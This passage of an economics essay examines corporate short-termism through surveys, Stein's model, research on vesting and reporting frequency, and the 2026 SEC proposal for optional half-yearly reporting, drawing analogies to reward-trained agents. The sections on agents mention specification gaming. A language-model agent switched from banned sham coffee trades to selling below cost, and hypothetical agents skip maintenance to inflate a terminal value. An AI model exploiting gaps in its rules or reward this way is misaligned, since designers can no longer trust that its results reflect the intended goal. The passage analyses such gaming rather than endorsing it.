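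The 80% figure is weaker evidence of short-termism than it looks. The question covered research, advertising and maintenance together and included no harm from the cut. A company loses nothing by cancelling a useless advertising campaign in December, for example. The question about delaying a project did include a loss, and more than half of the executives still agreed to the delay.

In another question, the executives judged a project. Their company's cost of capital is 12%, and the project returns 16% at the same risk. If the project costs 100 and earns 16 a year for ever, those earnings are worth 133 at a discount rate of 12%, so the company should accept. But the project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expect $1.90 a share.

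| Earnings without the project | Earnings with it | Average probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

In the second case, the executives put the probability that their company would accept the project at 59% on average, though Graham and colleagues sometimes write as if 59% of executives would accept it. Of the executives, 18% were certain that their company would accept, 10% were certain that it would refuse, and the rest gave probabilities in between.

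The project is the same in every row, so a high hurdle rate can't explain why the probability of accepting it falls by 21 points once doing so means missing the forecast. In the fourth case the target is already out of reach, so an agent rewarded only for hitting it would have no reason to refuse. Yet only 12% of the executives were more willing to accept in that case than in the third. They seem to care about the size of a shortfall as well as whether there is one.

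### How far to trust the answers

These answers describe what a company might do. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may not act as they say, or may be repeating what they learned at business school. The companies surveyed were also larger and more profitable than average, and executives who resented the stock market may have been keener to reply, although early and late replies did not differ.

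The timing probably affected the answers too, because the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were recent and it was safer to admit to cutting maintenance than to adjusting the pension figures. But few people confess to misconduct they didn't commit, and Graham and colleagues suggest that value-destroying decisions may be more extensive than the survey results show.

Most of the executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil. If missing a target makes capital more expensive or worries customers, a small sacrifice to avoid missing it can be worthwhile, in which case it isn't short-termism. We can't tell from the survey whether the sacrifices were worthwhile, because it didn't measure how much harm a missed target does.

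Later surveys asked about pressure more generally. In one commissioned by the consultancy McKinsey and a Canadian pension investor, 79% of executives and directors felt the most pressure to deliver results over two years or less (Bailey, Bérubé and colleagues, 2014). According to the summary by FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, 73% thought companies should plan at least three years ahead, but only just over half said their management teams did.

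Executives can feel more short-term pressure without being under more of it. FCLTGlobal's *Rising to the Challenge of Short-termism* describes a survey of over 1,000 executives and directors that also found growing pressure. But it notes that since 2009 chief executives had stayed in their jobs longer and investors had held shares in large US companies longer.

### The rates companies say they use

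If executives are impatient, we would expect them to demand high returns from investments. Poterba and Summers (1995) asked the chief executives of large US companies for their discount rates in autumn 1990, for *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*. The average was 12.2% after inflation, well above the average return to shareholders and further above the return on debt. With inflation at 5%, that would be about 18% before adjusting for inflation. Meier and Tarhan also found unexpectedly high hurdle rates when they surveyed 127 companies for *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle*.

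Gormsen and Huber's *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025) draws on calls in which managers explain their results and plans to analysts. With a team of assistants, Gormsen and Huber read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts from 2002 to 2021. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%. Managers have reason to give accurate figures on these calls, because analysts can compare them with later results and lawyers can use them as evidence.

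On average, companies demanded a return of 15.7% and believed that their capital cost them 8.4%. Much of this gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. For example, if a new shop returns 15.7% on its own books, and head office spends 4.2% of the investment each year on running the shop, the real return is 11.5%. Gormsen and Huber also found an average hurdle rate of 11.5% where they were sure that the forecasts included all such costs. Only 15% of the hurdle rates met this condition, so this average is less certain than the overall one.

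The table converts these rates into discount factors for an agent that decides once a week, and shows the most that agent would pay for the machine that earns 1 a week forever.

| Rate | Per year | γ per week | Highest price for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' estimate of their cost of capital | 8.4% | 0.99845 | 644 |
| Hurdle rate, all head-office costs in the forecast | 11.5% | 0.99791 | 477 |
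| Hurdle rate, overall average | 15.7% | 0.99720 | 356 |
| Agent with γ = 0.99 | 69% | 0.99 | 99 |

A default setting in a training program can easily make an agent discount the future far more heavily than the companies whose hurdle rates have puzzled economists for decades.

Companies also change their hurdle rates slowly. Over periods of less than two years, a change in the cost of capital has almost no effect on the hurdle rate. After three or four years, a rise of one percentage point in the cost of capital goes with a rise of about a quarter of a point in the hurdle rate. The two move almost one for one only over periods of more than ten years. In the United States, the gap between them widened by about 2.5 points between 2002 and 2021, partly because capital became cheaper and companies didn't lower their hurdle rates to match, which can happen without anyone becoming less patient.

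The rates seem to influence decisions. When a company's gap widens by one point, its investment as a share of its capital is about 0.8 points lower over the following year.

### Why a high rate need not be short-sighted

A company may have good reason to turn down a project that returns more than its cost of capital, for example because it would gain more by waiting. Suppose a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 140 or 80, with equal chances. Investing now gains 10 on average. If the company will learn the project's value next year, it can wait and invest only if that value is 140, for an average gain of 20, or about 18 today at a discount rate of 10%. It should therefore wait, however patient it is. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, argue that the return companies demand above their cost of capital depends on the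 value of this option to wait.

Management time can also be scarce. If a company has the staff to supervise only one project, it should choose one that returns 20% over one that returns 12%, and a hurdle rate of 15% rules out the second. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) report that the gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital is wider in companies with financial or organisational constraints. It is also wider where there is little competition. That reflects less well on managers, since a company with weak rivals can miss good projects for years and still survive.

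Risk is another common explanation, but not a complete one. Summers (1986), in *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances*, asked 200 large corporations how they valued the tax they would save by writing off equipment over several years. These savings are fairly safe, so in theory a company should discount them at a riskless rate. Companies typically reported rates of around 15%. That could be impatience, or just the habit of using one rate for everything.

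Finally, people who propose projects tend to be optimistic, and a high hurdle rate can correct for that. Gormsen and Huber don't rule out this explanation, but they find that head-office costs are enough to explain the average hurdle rate.

Raising the discount rate is a crude correction, even when the motive is sensible. If forecasts overstate every year's profit by the same percentage, the right correction is an equal percentage cut to every year's figure. Raising the rate from 8% to 12% instead cuts the present value of a profit one year away by about 4%, and that of a profit 20 years away by 52%. This penalises slow projects most, though nobody intended it to. Discounting had a similar effect on language-model agents with long tasks.

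### Why a missed target matters so much

A high hurdle rate applies all year, so it would not by itself explain why the CFOs became more reluctant to invest when a forecast was at stake. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) report more of their reasons in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*. Of those surveyed, 86% said that meeting benchmarks builds credibility with investors, and more than 80% said that it supports the share price. Over three quarters mentioned managers' reputations, and one executive explained, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Bonuses mattered less than the researchers expected.

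Several CFOs admitted to making sacrifices under short-term pressure. One prominent company had enough money for four very valuable long-term projects but took on only two because its CFO was worried about the next few quarters.

The executives believed that investors expect every company to find a little extra profit when it needs to. If a company still misses its target, investors conclude that it had nothing left to find and may have worse problems. One CFO compared a miss to seeing a cockroach and assuming there are hundreds more behind the walls.

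### Stein's model

Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) had already shown how such expectations can trap managers even when investors are rational. In his model, a company's natural earnings combine a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, with temporary noise. Neither managers nor investors can see the two separately.

Managers can raise this year's earnings by b at the expense of next year's, for example by neglecting customers or leaving a good project undone. Stein calls this borrowing. Reported earnings are

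eₜ = natural earnings + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁),

where c is what last year's borrowing costs this year. Let the company's discount rate r be 10% and c(b) = 1.1b + 0.01b². The first unit borrowed costs 1.10 a year later, which is a fair price at 10%. Each further unit costs more because the company has to give up better and better projects. The owners would therefore prefer no borrowing at all.

Investors see only reported earnings. They treat a fraction α₀ of any surprise as lasting. This fraction is ¼ if the noise has 12 times the variance of the yearly drift. One extra unit of earnings today then makes investors expect an extra ¼ unit in every future year, which raises the share price by α₀/r, or 2.5 when r is 10%.

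Managers own shares and sell a fraction π of them each year at the market price. They borrow until one more unit brings in as much as it costs them:

1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π)·c′(b)/(1 + r).

The left side is the unit itself plus the extra money from selling shares at a higher price. The right side is next year's cost, which managers bear only on the shares they keep. If they sell nothing, c′(b) is 1.10 and they don't borrow. If they sell 5% of their shares a year, c′(b) is about 1.30, so they give up any hidden investment that returns less than about 30%. If they sell 10% a year, they give up any that returns less than about 53%.

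With π at 5%, managers borrow about 10 every year and lose about 12 to the previous year's borrowing, so a company that could earn 100 reports 98. Investors know about the borrowing, add back the missing 2 and correctly infer natural earnings of 100. But they will receive only 98 a year, so the company is worth 980 instead of 1,000, and its owners lose 20 even though investors are not misled.

Suppose that the managers stop. This year they still bear the cost of last year's borrowing, so they report 88. Investors assume that this includes the usual borrowing and infer natural earnings of 90. They lower their forecast by 2.5 a year and the share price by 25. Suppose also that the managers own the whole company at the start; with a smaller holding, their gains and losses would shrink in proportion. They lose 10 of this year's earnings and 1.25 on the shares they sell. They avoid a cost of 12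 next year, but to them that is worth only 0.95 × 12/1.1, or about 10.4. Stopping would leave them about 0.9 worse off, so they keep borrowing.

Honest reporting would be better for everyone, but it wouldn't last, because a manager who borrowed 10 when investors expected no borrowing would gain the same 0.9.

### How well the model fits

The interviews closely match the model's main idea, since CFOs said investors expect some inflation of earnings and treat its absence as a bad sign. The answers to the project question fit less well. In Stein's model, a lost cent lowers the share price by the same amount whether or not the company has already missed its forecast, so the probability of accepting the project should be the same in all four rows. In the survey, the probability fell sharply at the forecast and only slightly after that.

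Stein also expected less pressure on young companies whose value depends on products they have yet to develop, because current earnings tell investors little about them. But 72% of the technology companies in the survey would delay a project to meet a target, compared with 53% of the others. This is a weak test of his prediction, because most of the surveyed companies were large and established.

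The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers who care about the share price have no reason to neglect investment. He pointed out that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments, and concluded that investors are willing to wait for returns. Stein replies that prices would also rise if managers were too cautious, because investors who know that managers accept only projects returning over 30% would see an accepted project as very good news. Jensen also saw pressure from investors as a way to stop managers from wasting money on growth for its own sake. Stein accepts that it may do so, but doubts that outsiders can prevent wasteful spending without also preventing some useful spending.

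The trap arises only when investors can't identify an investment. They can see a new factory in the accounts, but not extra time spent with customers, which looks like any other running cost. Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary. Until 1985 its accounts recorded these stakes at cost and left out the small firms' losses. Then the accounting rules changed, and the losses began to reduce its reported profit. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. This is a single company, and other things may have changed, but the new rules did not alter the economics of the investments.

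### A manager and a trained agent

The manager and an agent with a short horizon both act on measures that leave out some later value, but those measures come from different sources.

| | Manager in Stein's model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Earnings, and a share price that investors infer from them | Rewards up to the cut-off, weighted by γ, and any terminal value |
| Why later value counts too little | Investors can't see the investment | Designers chose a low γ or left something out of the terminal value |
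| What the decision-maker stands to lose | Money, reputation and career | Reward |
| Who can change the measure | Owners, if investors and managers respond | Designers, by retraining the agent |

The CFO who dropped two good projects knew what the company was losing and could describe it to a researcher. If an agent trained with a low γ made the same decision, its value estimates would rate the projects as bad investments, so someone would have to recalculate the decision at the organisation's own discount rate to find the loss.

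Designers can also correct the fault on their own. They can raise γ from 0.99 to 0.998 without an audience reading the change as bad news and lowering the agent's reward. But a manager who stops borrowing has to get through the year in which the company reports 88, which investors may read as bad news.

That advantage disappears if the reward depends on what people infer from visible results. Suppose that supervisors rate an agent by its weekly sales and have learned to assume that it always adds a few rushed sales at the end of the week, so they mark every total down. An agent that stopped rushing would get a lower rating for better work, and training would steer it back to rushing, the same trap that Stein describes with investors in place of supervisors.

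Designers can also recreate the fear of dismissal. Suppose they end a training run whenever the agent misses a monthly target, and the agent otherwise earns a reward of 1 a week. Discounted at 10% a year, the future reward it would lose is worth about 545, so it should sacrifice up to almost that much to avoid a single miss. The designers may have added the rule only to save computing time on runs that were going badly.

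Changing the agent directly is also harder than the comparison suggests, because a higher γ can make learning unstable, and a company that rents a language model can't retrain it. The person who chooses the settings may also be a manager with a quarterly target, who has little reason to test an agent over two years.

### Which remedies carry over

Later vesting means that managers must wait longer before they can sell the shares they receive as pay. In Stein's model it lowers π, and reducing π from 5% to zero brings the return that managers demand down from 30% to 10%. The counterpart for an agent is a longer episode. Both have the same weakness, since a vesting date is itself a cut-off and the temptation returns as it approaches. Spreading the dates out helps managers. For an agent, designers can avoid the problem by adding a terminal value. (How managers behave around real vesting dates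 is a matter for company records.)

A share price is already a kind of terminal value, because it is an estimate of everything the company will earn later. In Stein's model, investors base this estimate on earnings, which managers can inflate. Designers can create the same problem if, for example, they value a business at the end of an episode as 545 times its last weekly profit. An agent that skips maintenance costing 1 in the last week gains 1 in profit and 545 in terminal value. If the designers instead use the average profit of the last 52 weeks, skipping it adds only about 10.5 to the terminal value, but the agent can make this gain in any of those weeks. It is safer to base the value on the state of the business, such as the condition of the machines and the number of customers who renew. Designers can often do this better than investors, since they may have access to all the agent's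 records.

Graham and colleagues suggest that companies should disclose how their past accounting estimates turned out. An organisation can apply the same idea to training by keeping the terminal values it used and comparing them a year or two later with what the assets earned.

They also recommend that companies give investors fewer quarterly forecasts. The frequency of reports matters less for an agent. With γ = 1, twelve monthly rewards add up to the same total as one yearly reward, so splitting the year doesn't make the agent less patient. The frequency would matter if the company replaced or retrained the agent after each disappointing month.

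In Stein's model, takeover defences and large cash reserves reduce short-termism because they protect managers from having to sell shares at today's price. An optimising agent has no shares to sell, so it doesn't need this protection.

Other remedies rely on managers knowing more about the owners' wishes than is written in their contracts. No contract can list everything a manager should look after, so boards depend on professional standards, the law and the manager's sense of the owners' wishes to fill the gaps. An agent that learns only from a numerical reward has none of these, so it gives no weight to anything its designers forget to include. Language-model agents are somewhere in between. For example, the agent stopped making sham coffee trades when they were banned, but it sold below cost instead, which the ban did not mention.

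## What company records show about short-termism

When a company cuts its research budget, its accounts show the saving but not what the research would have earned. The company may have lost a valuable product or stopped wasting money. Executives may admit to short-termism in a survey, but researchers have trouble finding it in company records. They need to compare similar companies under different amounts of short-term pressure, with evidence that the missing investment was worth making.

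### Listed and unlisted companies

Companies with shares on a stock exchange face analysts' forecasts every quarter, and unlisted companies generally don't. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared the two groups using more than 400,000 company-years of records on unlisted US companies from 2001 to 2011. Among companies of similar size, in the same industry and with similar opportunities, the unlisted ones invested substantially more. Their investment also rose or fell about four times as much when their opportunities changed. Listed companies can raise money more cheaply, so one might have expected the opposite.

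The comparison assumes that unlisted companies are under less short-term pressure and have fewer conflicts between owners and managers. That is plausible, since the owners often run the company or watch it closely. But managers of listed companies might invest too little because they want to avoid extra work, even if they aren't concerned about the share price.

To separate the two explanations, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly share prices react to earnings news. Listed and unlisted companies responded equally to new opportunities where prices did not react. Listed companies responded less where prices reacted more strongly, but unlisted companies did not. A preference for a quiet life would not obviously produce that pattern. Some unlisted companies may still invest too much, for example because an owner takes pride in a growing business.

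In Stein's model, managers inflate earnings by cutting investments that investors can't see. Asker and colleagues point out that managers can also cut visible investments if investors don't know how much the company ought to invest. For example, investors may see that a company has built one new factory without knowing that it should have built two.

### Shares that are about to vest

A chief executive who has $20 million in shares and plans to sell $1 million of them this quarter gains an extra $10,000 in cash if the price rises by 1%. The pressure to raise this quarter's price depends on that $1 million, not the whole holding. Actual sales are a poor measure of this pressure, though, because an executive who privately expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment.

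*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) relates chief executives' share sales and company investment to the value of shares and options due to vest each quarter, which is when the executive becomes free to sell them. Companies mostly fix these dates several years ahead. When the vesting amount was higher by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter. Growth in research and capital spending slowed by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets, or $2 million for a company with assets of $1 billion. That was 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets.

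The executives were also more likely to announce good news about earnings in those quarters, and their share sales clustered just after these announcements. The companies' earnings were more likely to beat the analysts' forecast by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat it by a wide one.

Boards could have produced this result by timing vesting dates for quarters with little to invest in, but they would have had to predict those quarters years in advance. The result also held when Edmans and colleagues used only shares granted at least two years earlier. A more serious possibility is that chief executives normally invest too much and that concern for the share price makes them stop. One might then expect them to cut other waste too, but Edmans and colleagues found no change in operating costs relative to sales. This evidence is indirect, and Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences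 of short term incentives*, still calls it difficult to show that such actions reduce long-term value.

Edmans and colleagues describe another study that supports the link between vesting and investment (Ladika and Sautner, 2016). A change in accounting rules led some companies to let options vest early, and investment at those companies then fell. A vesting date is a milder cut-off than the end of an agent's episode, because the chief executive usually keeps the job and holds other shares that vest later.

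### Research spending around profit targets

In the survey of financial executives, many said they would sacrifice some value to meet a forecast. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for signs of this in the accounts of about 1,500 listed US companies from 1990 to 2018. Profits clustered just above analysts' forecasts. Later in the period, companies were about 1.8 times as likely to narrowly meet the forecast as to narrowly miss it.

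The table compares companies on either side of the forecast.

| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | No clear difference |
| Growth in new patents over the next four years | 23% lower |
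| Pay of top executives | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that a top executive leaves in the following year | 2.8 points lower |
| Share price around the announcement | 4.4% higher |

Accounting rules help explain the pattern. A dollar saved on research raises this year's profit by a dollar, whereas the cost of a machine reduces profit gradually, as the machine loses value. Cutting research is therefore a quicker way to reach a profit target than cutting spending on machines.

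Terry says that these comparisons are not causal evidence. Companies partly choose whether they meet the forecast. If two companies are both about to miss it and only one cuts research to avoid missing, that company is counted among those that met the forecast, and its cut contributes to the difference between the two groups. The comparisons therefore show that some companies manipulate spending, but not how much research there would be without targets.

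### Targets as a discipline on managers

To estimate how much targets cost the economy, Terry built a model in which managers enjoy the prestige of a large research department, so each dollar of research feels to them like a cost of only 1 − φ dollars. Owners would stop spending when the last dollar of research brings in a dollar of discounted profit. Managers, if left alone, would continue until it brings in only 1 − φ dollars.

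A penalty for missing the forecast can correct this. Let θ be the size of the penalty, and let f(0) be the amount by which one more dollar of research raises the chance of a miss. The extra dollar then costs the manager

1 − φ + θ·f(0),

which equals 1 if θ·f(0) = φ. Suppose that φ is 0.09, close to Terry's estimate, and that profit varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10. Another unit of research raises the chance of a miss by about four percentage points, so a penalty worth 2.26 makes the manager spend exactly what the owners want.

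The full model is more complicated because managers know things about this year's profit that analysts don't. A manager who sees that profit will be close to the forecast cuts research just to meet it. Even so, Terry estimates that the targets raise company value for owners by more than 1%, despite leading to some bad cuts.

The rest of the economy does worse. Other companies learn from research they didn't pay for, so society gains more from the research than the company that does it. Terry estimates that short-term pressure lowers US growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and that without this pressure, output would be about 0.25% higher after five years.

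That number depends heavily on the model. In a 2017 draft of the paper, Terry put the cost at 0.1% a year, about twice as much. The published model reproduces the clustering of profits fairly well, but research spending follows sales much more closely in the model than in the data. The assumption about why managers cut research matters even more. If they cut it because investors would otherwise misread low earnings, as in Stein's model, the owners lose too. Research cuts at companies with profits near the forecast are consistent with both accounts.

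### Impatience in share prices

The pressure might also come from investors who discount distant profits too heavily. Andrew Haldane and Richard Davies of the Bank of England tested for this in 2011 using the share prices of several hundred British and US companies. They concluded that investors valued cash due in five years as if it were at least eight years away, and cash due in ten years as if it were at least sixteen away.

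If the proper discount rate is 8% a year, discounting a payoff five years away as if it were eight years away is equivalent to using a rate of about 13%. For an agent with weekly steps, this would lower the discount factor from 0.9985 to 0.9976.

The estimate is reliable only if it correctly assumes what investors expected and how much extra return they needed for risk. If companies later do better than anyone had reason to expect, their earlier share prices look too low, even if investors were perfectly patient. Prices also look too low if the estimate understates the risk.

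### Two changes in how often companies report

A rule change can provide a cleaner comparison, because companies don't choose when it happens. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia*, studied the period from 1950 to 1970, when many US companies had to start reporting more often. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had required yearly reports since 1934. It began requiring half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had pressed for quarterly reports much earlier, and the smaller American Stock Exchange began pressing for them in 1962.

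Some companies therefore had to change while others were already reporting quarterly. Kraft and colleagues found 937 cases in which a company began to report more often, 545 of them involuntary. They matched the company in each case with one that did not change but was of similar size and in a similar industry, and compared the two for up to five years before and after the change.

Companies that had to report more often cut their yearly investment in fixed assets by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, relative to matched companies. The fall lasted at least five years. The investment gap between listed and unlisted companies in Asker and colleagues' study was reportedly larger, at 3.7% to 6.8% of assets.

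Kraft and colleagues also examined whether investment fell because more frequent reports stopped managers from wasting money. Sales growth fell afterwards and companies earned less from their assets, which one would not expect if they had cut waste. The fall in investment came mainly from industries where capital spending takes longer to pay off. Companies did not cut inventories or other short-term assets.

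The main alternative explanation is that the companies' prospects worsened at about the same time. Poorer prospects would reduce investment, sales growth and returns together, so the later results can't rule out this explanation. But the changes came at three different times, and the two groups' investment had moved in parallel beforehand. The result also held with controls for changes affecting a whole industry or state.

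The United Kingdom required companies to report more often from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2021), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, found that neither change had any real effect on investment.

| | United States, 1950–1970 | United Kingdom, 2007–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the rules | From yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports | From half-yearly to quarterly reports, then back |
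| Content of the extra reports | Financial statements | Mostly descriptions in words |
| Effect on investment | Down by 1.5% to 1.9% of assets | Virtually none |
| Other effects | Lower sales growth and productivity | More analysts and more company forecasts |

### What could explain the difference

The British reports contained much less information. Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier version of the British study, which found that 94% of companies newly subject to the rule published reports with no quarterly sales or earnings. Managers have little reason to fear a bad quarterly profit figure if the company doesn't publish it. On this view, the British study shows that extra descriptions do no harm, but it doesn't show what effect extra profit figures would have.

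The dates may matter as well. In 1955, an extra report could tell investors a great deal. By 2007, they had analysts' forecasts, company announcements and many other ways to judge a manager between reports, so one more report may have added little pressure. Kraft and colleagues, however, suggest that managers now care even more about the share price, so the study's figures may understate today's effect.

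These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if the United States let companies stop publishing quarterly accounts. Investment should rise if the content of the reports made the difference, but it should hardly change if pressure now comes mostly from other sources.

There is also evidence that descriptive reports can cause smaller distortions. Kraft and colleagues mention a study by Ernstberger and others of the European rule behind the British one, which found that companies did more to reach quarterly earnings benchmarks, for example by postponing spending. This is compatible with Nallareddy and colleagues' finding, because a company can postpone a training course by a month without investing less over the year.

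### The case that short-termism costs little

Kraft and colleagues trace complaints about short-termism to the economist William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and quote Warren Buffett's complaint in 1969 that markets were becoming more short-term. Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 2018 that if such warnings were right, the effects should already have appeared. Companies that had neglected good investments for decades should have been earning poor profits, yet US corporate profits were near record levels. Venture capital funds, which invest in young unlisted companies, should have made exceptional returns from the neglected projects, but he saw little sign of that.

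In a 2022 book, Mark Roe of Harvard Law School looked at the economy as a whole and found that research spending in the United States had risen as a share of the economy. Investment in buildings and equipment had weakened, but it had also weakened in countries where the stock market has less influence over companies. If one large company cuts back and returns money to its shareholders, they can invest it in another company, so a study of individual companies may record the cut but not where the money went.

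The sceptics' best evidence is perhaps the high share prices of companies with little current profit. A company that will earn nothing for ten years and then 100 a year for ever is worth about 579 at a discount rate of 8%, but only about 223 at the 13% implied by Haldane and Davies's figures. Investors that impatient would pay little for such companies, yet Amazon and Tesla raised money and reached very high valuations long before their profits could justify them.

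One reply is that Stein expected these companies to face the least pressure. Asker and colleagues found no difference between listed and unlisted companies where share prices do not respond to earnings news. A mature company that investors judge by its current earnings may still cut maintenance, even while investors pay high prices for shares in loss-making start-ups.

Healthy profits are also weaker evidence against short-termism than they seem. In the worked example of Stein's model, the company reported profits of 98 every year instead of 100. Those profits didn't decline, so Kaplan would have found no collapse after 40 years. In Terry's model, short-term pressure raises the value of companies while it lowers growth. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year is far too small to see in national statistics, which also reflect recessions, wars and new technology.

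Anyone who gives that last reply accepts that the total cost may be small, which concedes a good deal to the sceptics. Roe's point about money moving elsewhere is harder to answer with the existing studies. Unlisted companies may be taking on some of the projects that listed ones refuse. In that case, part of the gap that Asker and colleagues measured is a change in who invests, not a loss to the economy. But an unlisted company can't always take over an opportunity that depends on the listed company's own customers, patents or staff.

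### Frequent reports as monitoring

Suppose a manager's mistakes cost a company 1 million a month. Owners who see the accounts once a year may lose 12 million before they notice, compared with only 3 million if they see them quarterly. Owners therefore have a good reason to want short measurement periods even if they care about the distant future.

The danger comes from how owners react to quarterly figures. A good project and a bad one may both lose money for the first year, while customers get used to a new product. If owners dismiss managers after two bad quarters, managers will avoid both projects. Owners who check the figures every quarter but judge slow projects over several years can catch some mistakes early without discouraging managers from starting such projects. Designers can likewise check an agent's results every month for signs of failure, but reward it for results over a much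 longer period.

Frequent reports can also lower a company's cost of capital, because investors who know more about the company may accept a lower return. Kraft and colleagues cite Fu and others, who found this effect in the same period of US history. A company that earns 100 a year for ever is worth 1,000 at a cost of capital of 10%. If more frequent reports lower that cost to 9.5%, the company is still worth 1,000 when it earns only 95. Short-sighted decisions could then reduce earnings by up to 5 a year without leaving the owners worse off.

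The British evidence on monitoring is favourable too. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, report that more analysts followed companies under the quarterly rule and that their earnings forecasts became more accurate. However, a study by Butler and others, cited by Kraft and colleagues, found little evidence that the US quarterly rule made share prices reflect accounting information sooner.

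The kind of monitoring matters as well as its frequency. Edmans and colleagues found that vesting generally had a weaker effect on a company's investment when the company had more large shareholders. Someone who owns a tenth of a company has good reason to find out why earnings are low, so a manager who can explain a bad quarter has less to fear from it.

### The proposal to allow half-yearly reports

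On 5 May 2026, the SEC proposed letting US companies report every six months (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). A company now files three quarterly reports and one annual report each year. Under the proposal, it could tick a box on its annual report to replace the three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. The new report would contain the same kinds of information, and an auditor would still review the accounts. Companies that didn't tick the box would continue to report quarterly.

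President Trump called for half-yearly reporting in September 2025, saying it would help companies focus on the long term. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, put more emphasis on encouraging companies to go public and stay public. The United States had about 7,800 listed companies in 1997 and has about 4,700 now.

MFA (2026), a trade association for hedge funds and similar investors, reports estimated benefits from the change of $394 million a year and costs of $159 million. The estimated net benefit over ten years is $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion, which corresponds to a discount rate of roughly 3% to 7% a year. Some academics support giving companies the choice. According to the Rice Business article *10-Q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it*, the quarterly filing seldom contains earnings news that investors haven't already heard, but it gives them a standard record with legal force,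 which makes companies easier to compare.

Many investors don't want to lose that record. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, surveyed more than 2,500 of its members. About 70% opposed letting companies choose how often to report, and nearly 85% were concerned that companies would become harder to compare. CII, which represents pension funds and other large investors, calls quarterly accounts an important "reality check" on share prices in its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026). It doubts that they keep many companies off the stock market. In Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the regulator's work favours compulsory quarterly reports but considers letting companies choose better than compulsory half-yearly reports.

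Gluck (2026), in *S7-2026-15 Comments on SEC Proposal for Semiannual Reporting*, compiled public comments at the end of May and counted 479 against the proposal and 10 in favour. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, and satisfied companies had little reason to write.

Four professors at the Wharton School, Catherine Schrand, Christina Zhu, Paul Fischer and Richard Lambert, joined the critics in November. They concluded that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

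Few of these arguments concern investment directly, and the rule might have little effect on it. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that choose half-yearly reports to keep announcing quarterly results, at least at first, partly to stay in touch with investors. Many also have to prepare quarterly figures for lenders or other regulators. Managers who keep announcing quarterly profits would still have forecasts to meet.

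Investors might be suspicious of a company that chose to disclose less. Kraft and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Edmans and others in which managers want to commit to disclosing less, so that they can invest for the long term, but can't make that commitment credible. A manager with good news will always want to publish it, so investors treat silence as a bad sign. A rule that binds every company would avoid this problem, but the SEC's proposal lets each company choose.

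The effects of an optional rule will also be difficult to measure. If companies that switch go on to invest more, that may be because companies with long-term plans were the ones that switched. Researchers would need something that pushed similar companies towards different choices, as the exchanges' different rules did in the 1950s and 1960s.

The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. A&O Shearman expects final rules from the SEC's wider programme in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026), and the CFA Institute says that half-yearly reporting could begin that year. A shortage of commissioners need not delay a decision, because the SEC clarified in October, as one commissioner prepared to leave, that a single member's vote is enough on regulatory matters (Corso, *SEC Changes Quorum Requirements As Peirce Exits*, 2026). A&O Shearman warns that the reforms may not outlast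 the present administration, so a company that gives up quarterly reports might have to resume them within a few years.
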